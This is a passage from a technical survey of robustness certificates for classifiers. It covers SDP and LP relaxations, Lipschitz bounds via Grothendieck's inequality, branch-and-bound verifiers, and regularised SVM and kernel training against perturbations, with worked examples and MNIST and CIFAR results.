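Let the hidden units have input weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and let both output differences be 1. With slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$ between 0 and 1, the gradient is $(s_1 + s_2,\; s_1 - s_2)$. Its 1-norm is twice the larger slope, so $Q = 2$. In a ReLU network, the 1-norm reaches this value at the input $(1, 0)$, where both units are active. Treating the slopes as free variables therefore does not loosen a bound that must hold at every input in this example.

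After rescaling the slopes to lie between −1 and 1, the objective with the best $t$ is

$$\tfrac12 \big( |2 + s_1 + s_2| + |s_1 - s_2| \big).$$

Setting both $s_1$ and $s_2$ to 1 gives $\tfrac12(4 + 0) = 2$, and giving them opposite signs gives $\tfrac12(2 + 2) = 2$. In the SDP, $s_1$, $s_2$ and the constant 1 become unit vectors. The best arrangement places $s_1$ and $s_2$ at 45 degrees on either side of the constant's vector. Their sum and difference then both have length $\sqrt2$, and the objective is $\tfrac12(2 + \sqrt2 + \sqrt2) = 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$.

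The dual gives a proof that one can check by hand. With $y = (y_0, t_1, t_2, s_1, s_2)$ and $c = (2, 4, 2, 1, 1)$, expanding the brackets confirms that

$$\sum_i c_i y_i^2 - y^\top M y = 2(y_0 - t_1)^2 + (s_1 - t_1 - t_2)^2 + (s_2 - t_1 + t_2)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so $y^\top M y$ is at most $2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10$ when every entry of $y$ is at most 1 in size. This proves a bound of $10/4 = 2.5$. Setting every $c_i$ to zero gives a weaker bound of about 3.06. The best choice, $c = (2,\, 2 + \sqrt2,\, \sqrt2,\, \sqrt2,\, \sqrt2)$, reaches the SDP optimum of 2.41.

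For comparison, the spectral norm of $W$ is $\sqrt2$, its Frobenius norm is 2, and the length of $v$ is $\sqrt2$. The product bounds also include a factor of $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt2$.

| Bound | Value | Largest fall in the margin at $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic problem | 2 | 0.200 |
| SDP | $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ | 0.241 |
| Spectral product | $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ | 0.283 |
| Frobenius product | 4 | 0.400 |

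At an input with a margin of 0.25, the SDP certifies the decision against changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate, but neither product bound does.

### One programme for all inputs

The matrix $M$ contains only weights, so $S$ is the same at every input and is a global Lipschitz constant for the margin in the infinity-norm. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of $v$, and reversing the sign of $t$ cancels this, so each pair of classes needs only one programme and ten digits need 45. Raghunathan and colleagues solved the dual form with a standard solver in roughly 10 minutes per pair, or about 8 hours per network. After that, certifying an image takes one evaluation of the network and nine comparisons. The certified radius is the smallest ratio $g_j(x)/S_j$, and it needs no cap because the bound holds for perturbations of any size.

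The certificate can be loose because $S$ does not depend on where the input lies. For the earlier ReLU network with scores $\sigma(x_1)$ and $\sigma(x_2)$, the margin at the input $(1, -1)$ is 1. The second unit stays off as long as no coordinate changes by more than 1, so only the first coordinate affects the margin, and the true distance in the infinity-norm is 1. The SDP allows both units to be active, which gives $S = 2$ and a certified radius of only 0.5. Here $S$ equals $Q$, so the relaxation is exact and the gap comes entirely from letting the slopes vary independently of the input. Restricting the slopes to those reachable from a given input would help, but it would require a new programme for each input.

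Adding copies of a unit whose outputs cancel also weakens this certificate. If we add two copies of the first hidden unit to the worked example, with output differences of 10 and −10, the bound allows one copy to be on while the other is off. $Q$ rises from 2 to 22, and the SDP value is at least as large.

### How tight the bound was on five MNIST networks

On all five of their MNIST networks, Raghunathan and colleagues found the SDP bound tighter than the product bounds. They also compared it with a lower bound, the error under PGD, which they ran from five random starting points for each of the 10,000 test images. The distance between the SDP bound and this attacked error varied widely:

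- **Ordinary training:** The network had no explicit regularisation, and the SDP bound was too high to give a useful guarantee.
- **Frobenius penalty:** The SDP bound was fairly close to the attacked error, but the network was not robust. PGD with changes of 0.1 per pixel caused an error above 35%.
- **Spectral penalty:** This network also had an attacked error above 35%.
- **Adversarial training:** PGD caused an error of only 11%, but the SDP bound was far higher.
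- **Training on the SDP's dual:** PGD caused an error of about 16%, and the certified error was 35%.

The large gap for the adversarially trained network could mean that the certificate was loose or that PGD had missed successful attacks. A sixth network gives clearer evidence of looseness. Kolter and Wong had trained it, with the same architecture, to do well under their own certificate, which uses linear programmes. That certificate proved that no attack within 0.1 per pixel could cause an error above 26%, whereas the SDP gave a bound of 93%, which was therefore at least 67 percentage points too high. Each certificate worked well only on the network trained for it. On the network that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained using the SDP, the SDP gave a bound of 35% and the linear programmes gave 99%.

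### How far the SDP can overshoot

In 2018 the SDP had no guarantee of tightness. Wang and colleagues supplied one four years later by recognising the problem as a case of Grothendieck's inequality, a result from functional analysis. The inequality states that there is a constant $K_G$ such that, for every real matrix $A$,

$$\max_{\text{unit vectors } p_i, q_j} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \langle p_i, q_j \rangle \le K_G \max_{\text{signs } a_i, b_j} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, a_i b_j.$$

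The maximum on the right has the form of the quadratic problem, and the one on the left has the form of its SDP relaxation. The signs $a_i$ correspond to $t$, and the signs $b_j$ correspond to $s$ together with the constant 1. Treating the constant as a free sign changes nothing, because reversing every sign at once leaves the objective the same. It follows that

$$Q \le S \le K_G\, Q.$$

The exact value of $K_G$ is unknown, but work in 2026 narrowed its range. *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound from about 1.677 to 1.7135. *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* (Heilman, Jones and Malavolta, 2026) then proved, with the help of AI tools, that $K_G$ lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality* (Peng, 2026) gives another computer-assisted proof that it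 is below 1.77988. Wang and colleagues used the older upper bound of 1.783, so the guarantee has improved by less than 0.2%, and the new lower bound leaves little room for further improvement.

The constant factor depends on the structure of $M$, whose non-zero entries only connect $t$ with the other variables. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) notes that for general quadratic problems over signs, the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of variables. The gap is at most $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but $M$ has some, so this better factor does not apply.

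A much better general method is unlikely. Wang and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can approximate $Q$ arbitrarily closely unless P = NP. They also cite a result that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than $K_G$ for the sign problem in Grothendieck's inequality, assuming the unique games conjecture, an unproved but widely used hypothesis in complexity theory. This limit also applies to networks, because pairs of hidden units with equal input weights and opposite output weights can encode any matrix $A$.

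The guarantee relates $S$ only to $Q$, not to the network's actual sensitivity, and $Q$ was already 11 times too large with the cancelling copies. Still, on any network, including the adversarially trained one, dropping the rank condition can inflate the bound on the margin's fall by at most 78%. Any excess beyond that must come from the freed slopes or from using the steepest gradient for the whole path.

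#### Measured gaps

Wang and colleagues also measured the gap on ReLU networks they had trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, all more than 92% accurate. The table shows bounds on the 1-norm of the gradient of the score for the digit 8. The sampled column gives the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true global constant. The last column is their Euclidean product of layer norms multiplied by 28.

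| Hidden units | Largest sampled gradient | Exact $Q$ | SDP | SDP divided by sampled | Product of layer norms × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 135 | 135 | 142 | 1.06 | 309 |
| 16 | 175 | 175 | 185 | 1.06 | 390 |
| 64 | 254 | not computed | 288 | 1.13 | 630 |
| 128 | 266 | not computed | 346 | 1.30 | 867 |
| 256 | 307 | not computed | 425 | 1.38 | 1,000 |

For the two smallest networks, trying every slope pattern gave the exact value of $Q$. It matched the largest sampled gradient, so freeing the slopes did not loosen the global bound, and the SDP bound was only about 6% higher. The ratios for the wider networks are harder to interpret because they may reflect slack in the relaxation, slope patterns that no input produces, or steep regions that the samples missed. Still, the SDP overestimated the global constant of the widest network by at most 38%.

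A constant of 425 is still too large to be of much use, because it allows the score to change by 42.5 when every pixel moves by 0.1. The sampled gradients show that the true global constant is at least 307, so even a perfect global bound would allow a change of at least 30.7. For an ordinarily trained network like this one, a tighter relaxation would therefore help far less than a separate bound around each input, or training the network to have a smaller constant.

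### LipSDP, the Euclidean counterpart

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a similar certificate for Euclidean perturbations, called LipSDP. It works with pairs of inputs instead of gradients. Let $p$ be the difference between two inputs, and let $q_r$ be the resulting change in the output of hidden unit $r$. The unit's average slope between the two inputs lies between 0 and 1, which implies

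$$q_r \big( \langle u_r, p \rangle - q_r \big) \ge 0.$$

The margin changes by $\langle v, q \rangle$. Multiplying each inequality by a non-negative weight $2\lambda_r$ and adding it to the squared change gives

$$\langle v, q \rangle^2 \le \langle v, q \rangle^2 + 2 \sum_r \lambda_r\, q_r \big( \langle u_r, p \rangle - q_r \big).$$

If the right-hand side is at most $\rho \|p\|_2^2$ for all vectors $p$ and $q$, including those the network cannot produce, then $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. This condition requires that a certain matrix, with entries linear in $\rho$ and the weights $\lambda_r$, have no positive eigenvalues, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is an SDP. As with the dual of Raghunathan and colleagues, any admissible choice of weights gives a valid bound.

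Wang and colleagues proved that LipSDP for one hidden layer is the dual of the natural SDP relaxation for the Euclidean problem, which maximises $\|W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s\|_2$ over the freed slopes $s$. In their experiments, the two programmes gave identical values on all five networks. LipSDP and the 2018 certificate therefore apply the same idea to different norms. The Euclidean version has a better worst-case factor, $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$, because the matrix in its squared objective has no negative eigenvalues.

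Converting LipSDP's Euclidean constant to the infinity norm reintroduces the factor of 28. For the network with 256 hidden units, the constant of 18.6 becomes a bound of about 521, which is about 22% larger than the 425 that the direct programme gave.

#### An unsound variant

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. The version above has one weight per hidden unit, a faster one shares a single weight across each layer, and a third, meant to be the most accurate, adds constraints that link pairs of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that the third version is wrong. Its counterexample is a network with two hyperbolic tangent units that closely follows a cosine curve. The network's true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the programme accepts any positive constant, however small.

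The error is to treat two hidden units as two points on the same activation curve. If the input to one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to another rises from 0 to 1, the first unit's output stays at zero while the second's rises by 1. The first unit's input changes more but its output changes less, which the linking constraint forbids. The other two versions do not use this constraint and remain valid.

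#### Larger and tighter programmes

LipSDP with one weight per unit took about 5 seconds for a network with 500 hidden units and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Both LipSDP and the infinity-norm version of Wang and colleagues extend to deeper networks, but no constant-factor guarantee is known for those networks. On a network with eight layers, the infinity-norm bound was more than seven times the largest sampled gradient.

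Memory also limits standard solvers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a reformulation of LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem, which preserves the optimal bound and allows gradient-based methods that need much less memory. Raghunathan and colleagues made a similar change in 2018 when they used the dual, which has a largest-eigenvalue term, for training.

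Both programmes discard the link between each ReLU's slope and its input. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) restores this link by describing the slope with polynomial constraints that depend on the input. These constraints lead to a series of increasingly large SDPs, which can bound the Lipschitz constant globally or within a ball around a single input.

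## Certificates computed separately for each input

One can also bound the margin directly over the ball around a single input, whereas the SDP in the previous section bounds the gradient once for all inputs. Many ReLU units stay active or stay inactive throughout a small ball, so only the others need an approximation. But each input needs its own optimisation problem.

### Replacing each ReLU with a triangle

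Let $a$ be the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit with weight vector $u_r$. If each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, then $a$ lies between

$$l = \langle u_r, x \rangle - \epsilon \|u_r\|_1 \quad \text{and} \quad h = \langle u_r, x \rangle + \epsilon \|u_r\|_1.$$

If $l \ge 0$, the unit is active throughout the ball and its output $z$ equals $a$. If $h \le 0$, its output is always zero. The unit is undecided only if the range includes both signs. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, let the output of an undecided unit take any value in a triangle:

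$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{h\,(a - l)}{h - l}.$$

The upper side of the triangle joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, so no smaller convex set contains the graph. For a unit with input range $[-1, 2]$, the upper side gives the bound $z \le \tfrac23 (a + 1)$.

| Input $a$ | True output | Outputs in the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.33 |
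| 2 | 2 | 2 |

The error is largest at zero, where the ReLU bends. It shrinks in proportion to the range, so a range of $[-0.1, 0.2]$ would give an error of at most 0.067.

With these constraints, finding the smallest margin in the ball is a linear programme (LP). Solving an LP for every image and every rival would be slow, so Wong and Kolter use its dual, where any admissible solution again gives a valid bound. For one hidden layer, this means replacing each undecided unit with a straight line. The line is the upper side of the triangle if the unit's output lowers the margin, and a parallel line through the origin if it raises the margin. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and the dual norm gives its minimum over the ball, as for a linear classifier. The calculation takes one backward pass through a slightly modified network. In deeper networks, the same method gives the ranges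 of later units, one layer at a time.

The earlier ReLU network with scores $\sigma(x_1)$ and $\sigma(x_2)$ shows the benefit of computing a certificate for a single input. Neither unit switches between active and inactive within distance 1 of $(1, -1)$, so the LP needs no triangle relaxations and certifies the full distance of 1, compared with 0.5 from the input-independent SDP.

Wong and Kolter also trained networks to do well under their bound, and one convolutional network reached a certified error of 5.8% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. However, if training does not keep the number of undecided units low, the errors of many triangles add up. The LP also treats the units separately, so for a given input, the outputs it allows for one unit do not depend on the output of any other.

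### Keeping the relations between units

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z\,(z - a) = 0.$$

The equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $a$, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The requirement that pixel $y_i$ lie between $l_i$ and $h_i$ is also a quadratic constraint, $y_i^2 \le (l_i + h_i)\,y_i - l_i h_i$. As in their earlier SDP, they lift the variables to a matrix $P$ and drop the rank condition. The variables are now the pixels and the outputs of the units instead of slopes and signs. This version works for any number of layers.

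Each number again becomes a vector, whose component along a fixed unit vector is the number's value. For a ReLU, the equation $z(z - a) = 0$ now requires the vector for $z$ to be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for $z$ and $a$. This places $z$ on a sphere that has the vector for $a$ as a diameter. If that vector has value $s$ and length $L$, the largest output that the SDP allows is

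$$\frac{s + L}{2}.$$

When $L = |s|$, the formula gives the true output, $\max(s, 0)$. The SDP overestimates the output when the vector's length $L$ exceeds $|s|$, and the range constraint $L^2 \le (l + h)\,s - lh$ limits how large $L$ can be.

For the unit with range $[-1, 2]$, this gives $L^2 \le s + 2$. At $s = 0$ the SDP allows outputs up to $\sqrt2 / 2 \approx 0.71$, slightly more than the triangle's 0.67. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the LP is tighter for a single unit and that the SDP has an advantage when there are several units.

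They illustrate this with the worked example from the previous section, two units with input weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ whose outputs are added. Around the input $(0, 0)$, with changes of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate, the largest possible sum is $2\epsilon$. Each unit's input ranges from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$. At the point $(\epsilon, 0)$, both triangles allow an output of $1.5\epsilon$, so the LP gives a bound of $3\epsilon$. In the SDP, the input vectors of the two units are the sum and the difference of the same two pixel vectors. Their squared lengths add up to at most $4\epsilon^2$, so they cannot both reach the maximum length of $2\epsilon$. The SDP's bound is therefore $(1 + \sqrt2)\,\epsilon \approx 2.41\epsilon$. The input-independent SDP gives the same value here because both units are undecided around this input.

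The difference grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with $m$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, where every input weight is set to 1 or −1 at random and the hidden units' outputs are added. The LP's bound is at least $md/2$, while the SDP's is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt{d} + d\sqrt{m}$. If $m = d$, their ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

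### Results on networks trained for other purposes

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the new SDP on three MNIST networks trained without it. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 units; the first of these was trained with the input-independent SDP and the second with Wong and Kolter's LP bound. The third network had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was adversarially trained with PGD. The first row of the table gives the error under attack, and the rows below give the certified errors, all for 1,000 test images and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

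| Method | Trained with the input-independent SDP | Trained with the LP bound | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Per-input SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LP | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Input-independent SDP | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The per-input SDP gave the lowest certified error on all three networks, including the two trained for a different certificate. On the adversarially trained network, the LP certified nothing, whereas the SDP bounded the error under any attack at 18%. Much of an adversarially trained network's robustness can therefore be provable even when a certificate that takes less compute fails.

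The number of undecided units explains much of the variation in the LP's results. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden units could switch in the network trained with the LP bound, compared with 75% in the one trained with the input-independent SDP. For the deeper network, the per-input SDP's certified error rose above 90% without range constraints on the hidden layers.

Some images were neither successfully attacked nor certified. Their average margin after the PGD attack was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified images. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks might succeed on many of them, in which case the SDP's bound is closer to the true error than it appears in the table.

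The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the LP took about 5 minutes. At that rate, the SDP would take more than 17 days for 1,000 images, compared with about 8 hours per network for the input-independent SDP.

### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

The SDP is exact if its optimum equals that of the original problem. This happens when the vectors in an optimal solution all point along the fixed unit vector, so that $P$ has rank one.

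#### Conditions on the input set

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) studies DeepSDP, an SDP by Fazlyab and colleagues that uses the same quadratic description of the ReLU to bound the set of outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. The paper proves that, for a single unit, the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of the unit's input range is not negative. The range $[-1, 2]$ meets this condition, and the SDP correctly finds a maximum output of 2. It still allows an output of 0.71 at an input of zero, where the ReLU gives 0, but this does not affect the maximum.

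The range $[-4, 1]$ violates the condition. The formula $(s + L)/2$ with $L^2 \le 4 - 3s$ reaches 1.04 at $s \approx 0.58$, above the true maximum of 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the maximum output, the SDP is exact if the range extends no more than three times as far below zero as above it.

For rectangular input sets, such as the infinity-norm ball, Azuma and colleagues assume that each hidden unit reads only its own input coordinate. The problem then splits into one-unit problems, and the midpoint condition has to hold for each.

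The relaxation for one hidden layer is not always exact on ellipsoidal input sets, which they define as Euclidean balls, although their theorem states that it is. The SDP is loose on the range $[-4, 1]$, which is a one-dimensional ball with centre −1.5 and radius 2.5. The theorem can also fail when every unit satisfies the midpoint condition. One example is the unit disc around zero with six ReLUs whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 60 degrees apart. The sum of their outputs is at most 2 on the disc. In the SDP, the two coordinates can become perpendicular vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, both with value zero. Each unit's output can then reach $1/(2\sqrt2)$, for a total of about 2.12. The proof wrongly treats certain multipliers as constants, although they depend on the vectors being optimised.

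In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) prove that a larger SDP, which also includes products of up to four variables, is exact under several conditions. Each undecided unit may share inputs with at most one other undecided unit. The shared inputs must affect both units through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor, and each unit's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. The objective is also restricted. In a fully connected image classifier, every unit normally takes every pixel as input, so these conditions hold only for images with at most one undecided unit.

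#### A least-squares version of the attack

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, allows general weight matrices but changes the attack. The attacker looks for the closest input whose hidden outputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of a target $t$:

$$\min_y \|y - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\sigma(Wy) - t\|_2 \le \rho.$$

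The usual attack only requires a rival class's score to at least match the original class's, so the hidden outputs must lie in a half-space. A half-space is the limit of a ball whose radius and centre both go to infinity, so the least-squares problem approaches the usual attack problem as $\rho$ grows and the target moves away.

For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the SDP is exact if the original input already meets the constraint, which makes the answer zero, or if

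$$\rho < \frac{t_{\min}}{2(1 + \kappa)} \quad \text{and} \quad \|Wx - t\|_\infty < \frac{t_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa}.$$

Here $t_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target, and $\kappa = \|W\|_2^2\, \|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$ measures how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. Every entry of the target must be positive, the ball around the target must be small, and the starting point must not be too far away. The matrix $WW^\top$ must also be invertible, which rules out layers with more hidden units than inputs.

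With a single unit, a target of 1 and a starting input of −1, the SDP is exact for $\rho$ below 0.5, loose from 0.5 up to 1, and exact again at 1 and above, where the attacker need not change anything. The theorem is therefore of little use for the usual attack, which corresponds to very large $\rho$ and a distant target. Zhang reports that the SDP for that problem is often loose in practice, even with one hidden layer.

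With several layers, the SDP is usually loose for the least-squares attack too. Zhang explains this with a network that applies the ReLU twice. The second ReLU doesn't change the true output, because the first never produces a negative number. But in the SDP, the first ReLU's output is a vector that may point away from the fixed unit vector, and the second ReLU can turn that vector's extra length into a larger output. For the range $[-1, 2]$ and an input of zero, the second ReLU raises the largest output the SDP allows from 0.71 to about 0.9.

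Experiments on a convolutional network agreed with this account. Zhang solved 1,000 instances for each setting. The share with an exact solution reached 100% when the problem included only the first layer, but was zero when it included two or more.

### How far SDP certification scales

The time to solve these programmes grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SDP methods remain impractical above about 10,000 units, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. Computation also grows with the number of classes, because the standard approach solves one programme for each rival class.

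Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, certify an image against all rival classes with a single programme. They add a variable for each rival that equals 1 if it is the most dangerous one and 0 otherwise, and relax these variables together with the rest. They also use a separate, smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, a technique from earlier work, and remove units that cannot switch between active and inactive. An inactive unit disappears, while an active one becomes a linear function of earlier layers. Removing these units shrinks the matrices but replaces some equations with looser inequalities.

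The table compares this method with two that solve a programme for each rival class, the original SDP from 2018 and a layered SDP from 2021. Each entry gives how many correctly classified images were certified and the average time per image on a 64-core machine. All three networks were fully connected and adversarially trained.

| Network and largest change per pixel | One SDP for all rivals | Layered SDP per rival | 2018 SDP per rival |
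|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 units, 0.026 | 25 of 96, 98 minutes | 41 of 96, 9 minutes | 1.9 hours, no count reported |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 units, 0.015 | 71 of 100, 84 minutes | 56 of 100, 15 minutes | 13.6 hours, no count reported |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 0.001 | 121 of 139, 35 minutes | 20 hours for a single image | solver failed |

The main advance of the single programme is that an SDP can now handle 100 classes. With ten classes, it was slower than the layered SDP on both networks and certified fewer images on the smaller one. The CIFAR-100 result is still modest. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and a change of 0.001 on the usual 0-to-1 scale is about a quarter of one colour level.

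### Branch-and-bound verifiers

Branch and bound, which Blaas and colleagues used for Gaussian processes, can also make a loose relaxation of a ReLU network exact. The verifier picks an undecided unit and treats the inputs that make it active separately from those that make it inactive. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. If a bound is still too weak, the verifier splits another unit. With enough time, it either proves the decision safe or finds an adversarial example, but the number of cases can double with every undecided unit.

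In the example with two units and an LP bound of $3\epsilon$, splitting the first unit lowers the bound to $2\epsilon$ where the unit is inactive but leaves it at $3\epsilon$ where the unit is active. Splitting the second unit within the active case lowers that bound to $2\epsilon$ too, so the overall bound is $2\epsilon$, which is exact. The SDP gives a bound of $2.41\epsilon$ without splitting, which is still above the exact answer.

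Most such verifiers use linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds on each unit through the network, much as Wong and Kolter do. Chiu and colleagues note that many highly ranked entries in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, use bound propagation and that it works particularly well for infinity-norm perturbations. Boyer and colleagues compare their method only with other SDPs, but they use one of these verifiers, α-β-CROWN, to compute the ranges of the hidden units.

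In an early comparison, the SDP did better than an exact method. Tjeng and Tedrake verified networks with mixed-integer programming, which also searches through the states of undecided units. For the network trained with the input-independent SDP, Raghunathan and colleagues quote Tjeng and Tedrake's certified error as 30%, compared with 20% for the per-input SDP. An exact method can't do worse than a relaxation if it finishes on every image, so the mixed-integer method presumably ran out of time on some. It reached certified errors of 4.4% and 7.2% on convolutional networks, which were too large for the SDP.

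Bound propagation can give loose bounds under Euclidean perturbations because it first encloses the ball in a box, whose corners in $n$ dimensions are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Suppose 100 ReLUs each read one coordinate of a point in the unit ball around zero. Each input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation gives $\sigma(x_i) \le \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12$, and the constant terms add up to 50. But $\sigma(x_i) = \tfrac12 x_i + \tfrac12 |x_i|$, and the absolute values of the coordinates add up to at most 10, so a constant of 5 is enough to bound the sum.

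SDP-CROWN uses this kind of correction. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and uses an SDP to derive a formula for a better constant term. The formula has one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP has about $n^2$ for a layer of $n$ units. Chiu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units, which is far too large for a full SDP. The table shows the share of images that each method verified under Euclidean perturbations.

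| Method | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (branch and bound) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (branch and bound with extra constraints) | 6.0% |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the three methods in the first rows took up to 289 seconds. Even the product of layer norms did much better than branch and bound, with almost no computation. Chiu and colleagues say that branch and bound works when the perturbation is small and few units are undecided, but can fail completely for larger perturbations.

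Boyer and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by using their SDP to compute the bounds in a branch-and-bound search, since weak bounds lead to excessive splitting. Each split also fixes the state of more units, which their method can then remove, so the SDPs would shrink as the search goes deeper.

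## Training kernel machines against perturbations

A certificate measures the robustness of a trained classifier. Training can also increase that robustness, and support vector machine training does so to some extent by default. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that training with the usual penalty on the size of the weights is equivalent to training on data that an adversary has perturbed within a fixed total budget.

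### The norm penalty as a shared budget

A linear classifier for two classes, with labels $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, predicts the sign of $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$. The margin of the correct class at a training point $x_i$ is $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$, which is negative if the classifier gets the point wrong. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, $\max(1 - m_i, 0)$, summed over the $n$ training points. This loss is zero for margins of at least 1 and increases by one for each unit the margin falls below 1.

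Now let an adversary move the training points, with a limit $c$ on the total length of all the moves. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, then for every $w$ and $b$

$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(1 - y_i f(x_i + \delta_i),\, 0\big) = \sum_{i=1}^n \max(1 - m_i,\, 0) + c\,\|w\|_*.$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty. The standard version squares the norm, which gives the same classifiers if the coefficient is adjusted to match.

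The proof starts from the fact that moving point $i$ by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|w\|_* \|\delta_i\|$. The hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls, so the total loss grows by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary can attain this bound by using the whole budget on a single misclassified point, where each unit of lost margin adds one unit of loss. Such a point exists because the data are not separable. With separable data the equality can fail. For example, if every margin is at least 2, lowering any one point's margin by 1 adds no loss.

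A perturbation budget shared across inputs differs from a fixed radius for each input. Suppose $w = (3, -4)$, so $\|w\|_2 = 5$, and the training set has three points with margins 2, 0.5 and −0.3.

| Margin | Hinge loss | Loss with a shared budget of 0.1 | Loss if every point can move by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

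A shared budget of $n\epsilon$ covers every case in which each point moves by at most $\epsilon$. In the example, the budget is 0.3 and the bound is 3.3, which is above the exact value of 2.8 because the adversary could use the entire budget on one point. Xu and colleagues consider a fixed radius for each point overly conservative because it lets all the points shift in the worst direction at once. That objection is reasonable if the disturbance is noise, but an attacker at test time can perturb each input separately, so the fixed radius is the better model of an attack.

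The equivalence also depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m_i})$, the slope is always below 1 in magnitude and is small for points with large margins. Bietti and colleagues note that robust training therefore regularises less when the data are easy to separate, and that the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the robust one. For linear regression, *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) proves an exact equivalence when the loss is a norm of the residuals and a matching matrix norm limits the perturbation of the whole data set. It also shows that the robust and regularised problems differ in general.

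### Perturbing feature vectors instead of inputs

The same theorem holds for kernel machines if the adversary perturbs the feature vectors $\varphi(x_i)$. The penalty then becomes $c\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$, the usual RKHS norm penalty for kernel machines. But the result is weaker than in the linear case because the Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points. The theorem's non-separability condition then fails, and the penalised objective is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

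The perturbations are also less realistic. Every Gaussian feature vector has length 1, and adding an arbitrary vector to it usually gives a vector that does not correspond to any input. A small change to the input causes only a small change to the feature vector, so protection in feature space carries over to inputs, but it also covers many perturbations that no attacker could produce. In the earlier example with training points at 1 and −1, the distance from $\varphi(1)$ to the decision boundary in feature space is 0.70, but the nearest input on the boundary is 0, whose feature vector is 1.12 from $\varphi(1)$.

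Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, also perturb feature vectors, but give each training point its own radius $\delta$. They study regression with the squared loss, where the inner maximum has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal H} \le \delta} \big(y_i - \langle f, \varphi(x_i) + d \rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y_i - f(x_i)| + \delta \|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2.$$

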